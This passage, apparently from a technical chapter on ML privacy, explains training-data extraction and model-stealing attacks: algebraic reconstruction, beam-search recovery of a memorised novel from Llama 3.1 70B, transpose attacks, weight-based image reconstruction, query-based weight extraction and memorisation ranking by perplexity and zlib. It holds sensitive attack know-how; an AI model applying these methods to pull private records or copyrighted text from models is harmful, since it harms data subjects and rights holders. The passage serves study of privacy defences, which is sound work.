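0 × (−2/7) + 1 × (3/7) + x × (−1/7) = 0,

so x = 3. The line's prediction at 3 is 15/7, and adding the residual of −1/7 gives y = 2. The attacker has recovered (3, 2) exactly, with two queries and no randomness.

Now suppose the attacker wrongly believes that the second record is (1, 1.9). The second residual becomes about 0.329, the missing one about −0.043, and the same steps lead to (7.67, 3.43). The attacker can't tell that this record is false, because a line fitted to it and the two supposed records would be exactly the company's line and would match every further query. Repeating the calculation gives the same false record, because the procedure is deterministic. The result is authentic only if the attacker's assumptions are true.

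Rounding causes a similar problem. If the service gives its predictions to two decimal places, 1.29 and 1.57, the attacker calculates (3.07, 2.01), which is close. With one decimal place, the result is (4, 2.4). The error grows because the last step divides by a small number, the sum of the known residuals.

There may also be more than one solution. If the missing record were (3, 4), all three points would lie on the line y = 1 + x, and both known residuals would be zero. Then (5, 6), or any other point on that line, would fit just as well. If two records were missing, the attacker would have two equations for four unknown numbers, and infinitely many pairs of records would satisfy them.

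### Informed adversaries

The attacker in this example is a small-scale version of the informed adversary described in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022). An informed adversary knows the training method, the finished model's weights and every training record except one, and may know something about the missing record. Balle and colleagues proved that exact recovery is possible for a wider family of models, including logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The company must have trained the model to its exact optimum and included an intercept, the constant term in the equation. Recovery is possible whether or not the model has overfitted its data.

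Few real attackers know all but one of the training records. Balle and colleagues chose this setting because a defence that stops such an attacker will also stop weaker ones. But it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, since an outsider with that much of a company's data would have little left to steal.

Neural networks offer no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network to recover the unknown image. They first trained thousands of imitations of the target model, each on the known records plus a different substitute image. From these, the attacking network learned to work out the extra image from the model. They tested the attack on small classifiers of handwritten digits and of colour photographs. Their benchmark was whichever image the attacker already had that was most similar to the unknown one, since an attack that gets no closer than this has recovered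 nothing specific.

| Attack | Error on digits | Error on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image already held | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction from logits alone | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction from weights, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The errors are average squared differences between pixels. The third row is important for an outsider because it shows the attack using only the logits for a few hundred chosen images. The attack still beat the benchmark, though on photographs it was much less accurate than with the weights. A service that returns only a category would not supply those logits.

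The attack depends heavily on knowing the model's starting weights, as the last row shows. Training normally starts from random weights, and an attacker who didn't know them did far worse than the benchmark. Building five million imitation models with varied starting weights did not help. But when a company fine-tunes a public model, anyone can download the starting weights. The classifiers tested had at most about 55,000 weights, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a large language model.

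The images are also approximate, unlike the regression solution, which is exact. The attacking network outputs an image for any input, and different training sets can produce the same weights.

### Why differential privacy rules certainty out

A developer can prevent guaranteed recovery by adding calibrated randomness during training. Under pure differential privacy, replacing one training record with another can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. The developer chooses ε, and smaller values give stronger protection.

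This limits what any attack can achieve. Suppose that an attacker who hasn't seen the model has at best a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record correctly. If the developer trains on an unrelated record instead, the model contains no information about the target, so the chance stays at one in a million. Training on the real record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, the chance rises to at most about 7.4 in a million. Balle and colleagues prove the general version, which also covers approximate guesses.

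The limit applies no matter how many queries the attacker sends, and it also applies to an attacker who has the weights. But it depends on how many guesses the attacker is allowed. A thief who can test 1,000 card numbers with a bank starts with up to 1,000 times the chance of success, so the limit rises to 7.4 in a thousand.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. If the attacker has already narrowed the record down to two equally likely candidates, multiplying one half by 7.4 gives more than 1, which sets no limit. A direct calculation from the definition still caps the chance of choosing correctly at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 88% for ε = 2. If the record is a random 128-bit key, the chance of guessing it is at most about 1.5 in 10^17 even at ε = 50, a guarantee normally far too weak to be useful. A model can therefore resist reconstruction while still revealing who was in the training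 set.

Two practical details weaken the guarantee. Developers commonly use an approximate version that adds a small allowance, δ, to the limit. Balle and colleagues set δ at 10 in a million in their experiments, which would raise the example's limit from 7.4 to 17.4 in a million. The basic guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If the same medical note appears ten times and the developer treats each copy as a separate record, the multiplier for the note becomes e^20, or about 485 million, which makes the limit too high to rule anything out. Repeated text, which models memorise most readily, therefore gets the least protection unless the developer removes or groups the copies first.

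When Balle and colleagues attacked digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, even fairly large values of ε prevented reconstruction with little loss of accuracy. At the strictest settings, the attacking network still produced realistic digits, but they looked nothing like the targeted training images. An attacker without the originals for comparison could easily have mistaken them for real training data.

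## What the weights reveal that queries do not

Someone who has a model's weights can read the probability of any token after any text, use any decoding method, calculate how each weight affects an output, or even run the layers in a different order. Services rarely offer their customers these options, but anyone can get them with an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, by downloading the files. When Balle and colleagues attacked classifiers of colour photographs, their average error with the weights was about a quarter of their error with logits alone.

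### A whole novel from a few words

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few popular titles almost completely. About 91% of the first Harry Potter novel was in 50-token passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of producing from the 50 tokens before them. For 43% of the book, the chance was at least 50%.

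Coincidence can't explain such figures. When the researchers ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended, Llama had less than one chance in a million billion of reproducing any given passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The whole book is still hard to extract, even when its short passages have high probabilities. The novel has about 106,000 tokens, or some 2,120 blocks of 50. Even if the model had a 99% chance of getting each block right, fewer than one in a billion sampling runs would reproduce the whole book.

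The researchers therefore used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and involves no random draws. Cooper and colleagues later adapted it to count near-copies. The researchers gave the model six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and their program followed eight candidates for 50 tokens at a time. It added the best candidate to the text and used roughly the last 3,000 tokens as the next prompt. After the first few pages, the prompt consisted almost entirely of the model's own output. The only other text the program supplied was the next chapter heading, which it inserted whenever the model signalled the end of the text.

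The result was a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same words in the same order. Most differences were in formatting or between British and American usage. The program produced identical text on two different sets of four chips, although some logits differed slightly.

In the first chapter, the model had Hagrid say that he would take Sirius his bike back. This line was not in the researchers' copy, but they found it in editions printed before 2004. A mismatch with one copy therefore doesn't prove that the model made the text up, since it may have trained on another edition.

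The opposite mistake is also possible. When the researchers gave the same model the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel that it had hardly memorised, it continued with a fluent first-person story that included the hero's nickname and another character from the book, but no text that they could identify as copied. A reader without a copy of the novel might easily have taken the story for the original text.

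The researchers had the books, which helped them get the method working. They needed nine attempts, adjusting the prompt's length and how they handled chapter breaks. The same program then recovered about the first 68% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" from its opening sentence.

Queries alone can sometimes recover as much as access to the weights. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, used queries to extract four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But someone with the weights can repeat the recovery later on the same model with the same settings, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

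### Running a model backwards

Meta had no evident reason to want Llama to store a Harry Potter novel, but an attacker who controls training can choose what a model stores. Amit, Levy and Mirsky demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Transpose Attack* (2023). They considered a thief who works inside a secure environment and is allowed to take out a trained model but no data.

The attack depends on a property of the tables of weights that connect a network's layers. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

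| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight in that output's column, so inputs of (1, 1, 1) give (3, 4). If the attacker swaps the table's rows and columns, the same six weights take two inputs and give three outputs, and (1, 1) becomes (1, 3, 3). Doing this to every layer and reversing the order of the layers produces a second network that needs no extra weights. This network turns a short list of numbers into an image, whereas the original model turns an image into a category.

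During training, the attacker alternates between improving the classifier and bringing the backward network's output for an index entry closer to the image assigned to that entry. Each entry combines a category with a running number, so the attacker can later request a specific image, such as the 472nd car.

Amit and colleagues numbered the images in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. In ordinary binary, 15 and 16 are 01111 and 10000, which differ in all five digits. In Gray code they are 01000 and 11000. Keeping consecutive entries similar increased the number of images the network could store.

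One small network stored all 60,000 training images from a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained on colour photographs of objects stored at least 5,000 recognisable images, and a face classifier stored about 21,000 pictures of 800 people. Image quality fell as the number of stored images rose, but a new face classifier trained on the 21,000 retrieved pictures still scored 64.3%, compared with 65.6% for one trained on the originals.

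The thief has good reason to believe that a retrieved image is authentic because the thief assigned it to that index entry during training. The image itself provides no such assurance. Unused entries also return something, so the thief has to know which entries are in use. Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr have since moved the tampering to an earlier stage by altering a pretrained model before the victim fine-tunes it.

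### Solving for the training images

The weights of a model that nobody has tampered with can also contain enough information to recover training images. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) showed this for small classifiers that sort images into two categories, such as animals and vehicles.

Suppose a positive output from the classifier means an animal and a negative one means a vehicle. Each training image has a label y, which is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Multiplying the output by y gives the image's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. Training reduces a penalty of log(1 + e^(−margin)) for each image. This penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margins up even after the classifier gets every image right.

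One way to increase the margins is simply to enlarge the weights. In a three-layer network of the kind Haim and colleagues studied, doubling all the weights multiplies every output by eight. The weights therefore keep growing, but their proportions settle down. Earlier mathematical work proved that, under certain conditions, the proportions approach those of a solution to a maximum-margin problem:

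make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible, with yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image xᵢ.

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is its overall size and Φ is the classifier's output. The task is to find the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. Strictly, the proof says only that the proportions approach a point that meets the standard conditions for such a solution, which may not be the best one. But one of those conditions is all the attack needs:

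θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) lists how much a slight increase in each weight would change the output for image i. The weights are a weighted sum of these gradients over the training images, where λᵢ is the contribution of image i. Only images whose margin is exactly 1 can contribute. For the others, λᵢ is zero because their margins would stay above 1 even if the weights were slightly smaller.

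A classifier with two inputs and two weights shows how this works. Its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight, so its gradient is just the input itself. Suppose the training set contains an animal at (1, 1) and a vehicle at (−1, 1). The maximum-margin weights are (1, 0), which give outputs of 1 and −1, so both margins are exactly 1. The weights are also the expected sum:

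½ × (1, 1) − ½ × (−1, 1) = (1, 0).

A second animal at (4, 3) would have a margin of 4, so adding it would not change these final weights, and nobody could recover it from them.

An attacker knows θ and has to find the images and their λ values. The search runs as follows:

1. Fill a set of candidate images with random noise and give each a random λ.
2. Calculate the weighted sum of their gradients and compare it with the real weights.
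3. Adjust the images and the λ values to reduce the difference, with penalties for negative λ values and impossible pixel values.
4. Repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

The attacker only needs a rough upper limit on the number of training images, because extra candidates can end up as duplicates or with a λ close to zero.

The weights seemed to hold enough information for this to work. Haim and colleagues' photograph classifier had about 4 million weights, each giving one equation. Its 500 training images, with 3,072 numbers each, amount to only about 1.5 million unknowns. The attack recovered many recognisable training images from this classifier and from another trained on 500 handwritten digits.

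These were favourable conditions. The researchers passed the whole training set through each network a million times, and the photograph classifier was right on only 77.6% of new images. They also judged their best results by comparing each one with the most similar training image, which an attacker without the training set could not do.

### Why many training sets fit the same weights

A system with more equations than unknowns can still have more than one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many training sets are possible for someone who knows nothing about the data beforehand. The paper builds false sets by splitting and merging training samples.

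In the two-input example, the animal at (1, 1) contributes ½ × (1, 1) to the weights. Splitting replaces it with animals at (1, 4) and (1, −2), each with a λ of ¼:

¼ × (1, 4) + ¼ × (1, −2) = (½, ½) = ½ × (1, 1).

The weights are the same as before, and both new animals have a margin of exactly 1. Animals at (1, 1001) and (1, −999) would fit just as well. Conversely, two real animals can be merged into one. If the training set had contained the animals at (1, 4) and (1, −2), an attacker could instead find their average, (1, 1), which was never in the data.

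With only two weights, we would expect many answers to fit, but Refael and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in much larger networks built from ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If two images switch on the same nodes, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the average image. Splitting or merging images therefore leaves all the equations satisfied, however many there are, provided the images involved switch on the same nodes and belong to the same category.

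For networks with two layers, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data does not span the whole input space. Suppose the top-left pixel is zero in every image in a set of handwritten digits. The final network's weights from that pixel are also zero, because they are sums of the pixel's values in the training images. An attacker could replace an image with two copies, setting the pixel to 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other, without changing any node's output. Any set of 500 photographs with 3,072 numbers each allows similar changes, because the photographs span at most 500 dimensions.

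Prior knowledge about the data helps the search. For example, a pixel value of 1,000 is clearly not real, so Haim and colleagues started their search at a suitable scale and penalised values outside the normal range.

Refael and colleagues tested what happens without that help. They trained a network on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the centre of a 784-dimensional space, and started the search at various distances. Even the five best recovered points were further from the training data when the search started further from distance 1. Yet every run fitted the weights about equally well, with scores between 330 and 332, so an attacker could not use the score to tell good reconstructions from bad ones.

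They also trained Haim and colleagues' three-layer design on photographs from CIFAR, a standard set of small colour images, after shifting all the pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 it failed entirely. The results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from merging.

A secret shift might therefore protect a company's data, but the normal range of pixel values is public, and Refael and colleagues accept that an attacker might work out the shifted range from the model. Authenticity is the more lasting problem, because an average of two similar faces can fit the weights and still look like a photograph of a real person. In earlier experiments cited by Refael and colleagues, Runkel and colleagues found that a search can arrive at plausible images that were never in the training data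 because of where it started.

More training does not solve the problem either, because the closer the network gets to satisfying the equations exactly, the more room there is to split samples in data that is nearly flat in some direction. An attacker with the weights still needs outside evidence that a recovered image is real.

### Copying a model through queries

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means working out a model's weights from a service's answers. It recovers the model rather than its training data, but an outsider who succeeded could then attack the copy to look for that data. An outsider with a perfect copy would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded the weights, with the same doubts about whether any recovered data was authentic.

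Simple models are easy to copy. Two predictions were enough to determine the regression line fitted to three records, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used a similar method to copy logistic regression models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. If the model returns a probability p, then log(p/(1 − p)) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose a model with one input returns 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 1. The logarithms are 0 and about 2, so the constant is 0 and the weight is about 2. A model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. The logistic models in the paper took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

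The attacks also copied small neural networks, though less exactly. For a network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. The attacks used the probabilities in each answer. When the answers contained only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries another attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues used model inversion on a classifier trained on photographs of 40 people, and produced a recognisable face for each person. They used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the classifier, then ran the inversion on the copy. By an earlier estimate, inversion through queries alone would have taken about 20,600 queries for one face and more than 800,000 for all 40, about 20 times as many as they used. The faces were visually indistinguishable from those obtained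 with the real weights but, like other products of inversion, they were not particular training photographs.

The same researchers did recover individual training samples from kernel logistic regression, a type of model that contains some of its training data. The model classifies a new input by its similarity to a stored set of training points. To copy the model, an attacker solves for these points along with the other unknowns, and so recovers them.

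They tested this on a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. Each answer contained ten probabilities, so about 5,000 queries gave them 50,000 equations, which they solved for 1,490 unknowns. The recovered points included clear likenesses of individual stored images. The attack assumed that the outsider knew how many images the model stored. When they attacked a model that stored 1,257 images but solved for only ten, they got something like the average image of each digit. No commercial machine-learning service offered this type of model at the time.

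### Finding the bends in a neural network

Solving all the equations at once becomes impractical for larger neural networks. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed recovering a ReLU network one layer at a time instead. The network's output changes linearly with its input, except at points where a node switches on or off. The output bends at those points, and the bends reveal the node's weights.

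Suppose a network with one input and one node computes f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6). An outsider who queries it at 1, 3 and 4 gets 0, 6 and 12. The slope between the last two points is 6, and extending that line back to zero puts the bend at x = 2. The outsider can therefore write the function as f(x) = 6 × max(0, x − 2), which has different weights but gives the same outputs, so no query could show which version the company has. To use Haim and colleagues' equation, the outsider would still have to find the right scale for the weights, because the equation holds for the trained weights but not for every equivalent set.

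The method is sensitive to rounding because the attacker has to measure slopes over short distances. Suppose the service keeps three significant digits. The true outputs at 3 and 3.001 are 6 and 6.006, but the service returns 6.00 and 6.01, so the slope appears to be 10 instead of 6. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps about 16 digits, while the 16-bit formats common in large models keep only two or three. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the efficient attacks in this line of work typically relied on 64-bit calculations and small or simple ReLU networks.

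If the service returns only a category, the attacker cannot see any slopes but can trace the border between two categories, which also bends where a node switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used these bends to make what they believe is the first complete copy of a trained deep ReLU network from labels alone. The bends reveal a node's weights except for their overall sign, plus or minus, which determines the side of the bend where the node is active. Earlier methods needed many more queries to find the sign, while Ito and colleagues calculated it from information they had already collected.

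The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 nodes each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and rely on high-precision calculations. Agreement on random inputs is weaker evidence than agreement on the images that the networks were trained to classify.

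### How much of a language model queries can recover

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered weights from commercial language models, but only from the last layer. This layer turns an internal list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state may have a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens, so the logits cannot vary independently.

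Suppose a model has a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of four tokens with logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. A hidden state of (1, 2) gives logits of (1, 2, 3, 0), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 5). Every other list of logits is a weighted sum of these two. The hidden state (4, 3), for example, gives (4, 3, 7, 5), which is their sum. An outsider can therefore learn the size of the hidden state by collecting lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. From the same lists, the outsider can recover the weights of the layer that turns the hidden state into logits, up to a transformation that the outsider cannot determine.

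The services did not show all the logits, but some let callers raise the logit of a chosen token and see the probabilities of the top few tokens. The researchers could work out the full list of logits by raising each token into the top few in turn and subtracting the amount they had added. They recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact hidden-state size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

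The last layer alone is not enough to run a model or recover a training text. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the methods for copying complete ReLU networks did not extend to commercial language models because these models accept only tokens, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain parts the methods could not handle, are far larger, and return numbers with limited precision.

By late 2026, researchers had overcome some of these obstacles in the laboratory. Zheng, Chen and Dong copied one complete block of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 3 December 2026). Their block was synthetic, and the largest version had just over a million weights. A real model stacks many such blocks.

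The attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight at this scale, or between 200,000 and 500,000 in total. It also worked when the block used 16-bit numbers. With the less precise of the two 16-bit formats tested, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8%, compared with about two parts in a million billion for 64-bit numbers. Zheng and colleagues also describe work from November 2026 by Lin and colleagues, who copied small synthetic transformers with several layers. That attack used 128-bit calculations and had access to more of the model's internal results.

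If the lower rate held for a model with 70 billion weights, copying it would take about 18 billion queries, or seven months at a thousand per second. A bigger obstacle is that Zheng and colleagues assumed access that customers of a commercial language model don't have. They knew the architecture, could feed the block any lists of numbers, and saw its complete output for the last position. Customers can send only tokens, and after many blocks of processing they get back text and perhaps a few probabilities.

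## Finding memorised samples without knowing what they are

A publisher who suspects a model of copying an article can test it with the article's own words. Someone who wants to discover unknown training data doesn't know which samples the model has memorised, or which inputs would make the model output them.

Trying every input is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^50, or about 10^235, possible prefixes of 50 tokens. Trying a billion every second since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10^27. Excluding gibberish would remove nearly all of these prefixes but still leave too many to try. Even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be 2^50 prefixes, which would take about 36,000 years to try at a thousand queries per second.

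The search is feasible only because many different openings can make a model produce the same memorised passage, so the outsider doesn't need the exact prefix. The usual approach is to generate a great deal of text and then work out which parts the model may have memorised.

### Generating and ranking text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, and had published the model but not the data. The researchers assumed that an outsider could see the probability the model assigns to any text, which is more than many services now allow.

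They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, with each sample 256 tokens long. For the first set, they started from an empty prompt. For the second, they lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that the openings varied widely before the model produced more likely text. For the third, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages.

The simplest way to rank the samples is by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

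perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ)),

where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does a lot of other text. Near the top of this ranking, the researchers found widely copied documents, such as a standard software licence, and many samples that just repeated a phrase like "I love you".

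Carlini and colleagues got better results by comparing perplexity with a second measure. The compression program zlib shortens repetitive text well but has no stored knowledge of particular documents. Suppose a repeated phrase and a list of user names both have a log-perplexity of 0.2, and zlib compresses the phrase to 30 bytes and the list to 600. Dividing log-perplexity by compressed size gives the list a score 20 times smaller, so it ranks as the better candidate. They also compared GPT-2's perplexity on each sample with that of two smaller versions, which memorise less, and with its own perplexity on a lower-case copy. Another score used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch, to catch a memorised passage surrounded by ordinary text.

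The researchers ranked each of three sets of samples by six scores, which gave 18 rankings. They picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, favouring those ranked highest, and used overlapping three-word sequences to remove near-duplicates. They then searched the web for each sample and marked it as memorised if a substantial part matched a page exactly.

A matching web page doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on it, so the researchers sent all 1,800 samples to GPT-2's developers, who searched the original training data. A passage counted as confirmed if all its three-token sequences occurred close together in the data. This test allowed for differences in how the text was split into tokens, but it could occasionally confirm a passage that was not identical. The search also couldn't find memorised passages that the researchers had overlooked.

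In total they confirmed 604 different memorised samples, about a third of the candidates. The table shows how many of the 100 samples from each ranking contained memorised text.

| Score | Empty prompt | High starting temperature | Web prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
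| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Most of the memorised text, such as news headlines, error logs and licences, would hold little interest for an attacker. But 16 samples contained private individuals' contact details, and one contained the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document.

Some samples combined real fragments into something false. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. Someone who checked the murder and the name separately would find a source for each. GPT-2 also produced several working web links, which the researchers didn't count because they couldn't find the source.

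Even the best ranking was wrong about a third of the time, but that is good enough for a filter because the researchers could check what it selected. Suppose 600 of the 600,000 samples contain memorised text, and a score flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 594 memorised samples and 5,994 others. Someone with access to the training data can check these roughly 6,600 samples instead of all 600,000, and misses only six memorised ones. Without that access, they have a list in which more than 90% of the samples are not memorised, even though the score misclassifies only 1% of each kind.

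### Looking for outputs that repeat

Many services return no probabilities, so an outsider can't calculate perplexity. Another sign of memorisation is that a model keeps producing nearly the same output. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so if the same prompt keeps producing almost identical ones, the model has probably memorised a training image.

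Nasr, Hayes, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, relied on this clue to search 175 million generated images. Their search was considerably easier because Stable Diffusion's training images and captions were public. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-copies and generated 500 pictures from each caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged the picture as memorised. Different pictures can measure as similar if they share a grey background, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared the two corresponding tiles that differed most.

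When they compared the flagged pictures with the training images, 94 were within a fixed distance of an original, and they found another 13 near-copies by eye. Their ranking could pick out 50 memorised images with no false positives. The 94 matches amount to only about one per 3,700 captions, even though the captions came from the most duplicated images.

Duplication makes the search easier, but a model can memorise an image that appears only once. The researchers also tested Imagen, a Google model that was not publicly available. They extracted 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 least like the rest of the training set. Each of those 3 appeared only once in the training set. The same approach on Stable Diffusion recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images.

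Models that take no text prompt are harder to search because there are no captions to try. The researchers trained 16 small models of this kind on CIFAR-10 photographs, generated about a million pictures, and found copies of 1,280 training images. But they did so by comparing every picture with the training set, and they acknowledge that this was not really an attack. Under a fixed distance limit, most of the apparent matches were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble hundreds of photographs, so the researchers counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to the next most similar ones.

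*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these searches depended heavily on captions, access to the training set, or several models trained on different data. Work that followed those searches has reduced some of this dependence. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that some memorised images appear after a single denoising step, so a search can test each caption with much less computation. For models that take no prompts, the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes training a classifier on the model's own pictures and using it instead of captions to steer generation.

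Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, looked for repeated outputs from Evo 2, a model that continues DNA sequences. They took openings of 300 or 500 bases (the letters of DNA) from known viruses and plasmids, and set out to generate 30 continuations of 5,000 bases for each, about 2.7 million in all. Using only the model's output, they kept any group of at least eight continuations in which every pair was at least 99% identical over at least 70% of their length.

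Of 888 such groups, 85 matched at least 500 bases of a reserved portion of the training data. Some of the others may have matched data outside that portion, so the true success rate could be higher than 9.6%. But matches can also be misleading, because related organisms share long DNA sequences. Only 22 groups matched a single record and passed the filters for repetitive DNA. When the researchers excluded records with a 99% identical counterpart in the collection that supplied the openings, 11 matches remained. With a 98% threshold, four remained.

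Ranking by perplexity would have misdirected this search. In a separate test with greedy decoding, Mao and colleagues took the continuation with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data, and 26 were too repetitive or too simple to pass the filters. Continuations that matched had a higher median perplexity than the rest. A score that works on English web text may therefore fail badly on a company's private records if they contain a different kind of repetition.

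### Starting from part of a text

An outsider may know how a training sample begins. For example, someone with a redacted document may want to recover the missing words. They then need to find the right ending, which is easier than searching everything the model has memorised.

One option is to generate several endings and rank them. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) generated 20 endings of 50 tokens for each of 1,000 passages that appeared once in GPT-Neo's training data. With the best generation method, the ending with the highest likelihood under the model was correct for 50.7% of passages. The passages came from a public extraction challenge, so this rate may not apply to ordinary training text. Most of the more elaborate scores did no better than likelihood, and the lower-case comparison that had worked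 well on GPT-2 did worse. Plain likelihood is a fairer comparison here because all the candidates for a passage continue the same text, whereas GPT-2's samples ranged from licences to random strings.

Ranking can't help if the right ending is not among the candidates. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, therefore changed how the ending is generated. For 10-token endings, they counted how many of the correct tokens the model did not rank first, given the correct text before each one. On Pythia 6.9B, the count was zero for 10.5% of training passages, so greedy decoding would recover those. It was one for 8.2% and two for 10.6%.

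Their method, Membership Decoding, looks for tokens that the model favours more than a general knowledge of language would explain. At each step it takes the 20 most likely tokens and compares their probabilities with those from a much smaller reference model, which has memorised less. If p is a token's probability in the target model and q is its probability in the reference model, the score is

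2p / (1.5q + 0.5).

Suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the correct word 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. The common word scores 0.71 and the correct word 1.39, so the method picks the correct word, whereas greedy decoding would pick the common one. The 0.5 in the formula prevents absurd choices. Without it, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the target model and 0.000001 in the reference model would beat both words, because the first probability is a thousand times the second. When Chen and Shokri tested a plain ratio of p to q, it recovered almost nothing.

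With the full score, Membership Decoding recovered between 4.9% and 9.1% of endings in which greedy decoding got one token wrong, depending on the size of the model, and less than 1% of those with two wrong. But it also got some endings wrong that greedy decoding got right. By a rough calculation from the averages for Pythia 6.9B, greedy decoding recovers 105 out of 1,000 passages. Membership Decoding recovers about 91 of those and 8 others, which is slightly fewer in total. An outsider could run both methods, but would then often have two different endings and no sure way to choose between them.

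The method can reveal an ending that the outsider has never seen, because it does not require the missing text. It requires a true prefix, a reference model that uses the same tokens, and a service that shows the top 20 probabilities after any text the caller chooses. It can't be used on services that report probabilities only for their own answers. Even with the required access, the correct token was outside the top 20 in roughly a quarter of the cases where greedy decoding failed.

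A model can predict several of ten tokens correctly in a text it has never seen, so Chen and Shokri go too far in describing the 89.5% of passages that greedy decoding can't complete as partially memorised. They tested only passages from the training data, so their figures don't distinguish memorisation from prediction. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text from its training data and on comparable text from later pages. The model completed 7.5% of 10-token endings from the training data and about 1.8% from the later pages, so prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

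A data owner who has the whole text can give the model much more help. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a book into scenes and asks a model to recall each one from its first sentence, a summary and a list of characters. A second model compares the answer with the real scene and describes what is missing or wrong, without quoting the book. The first model then tries again, up to five times.

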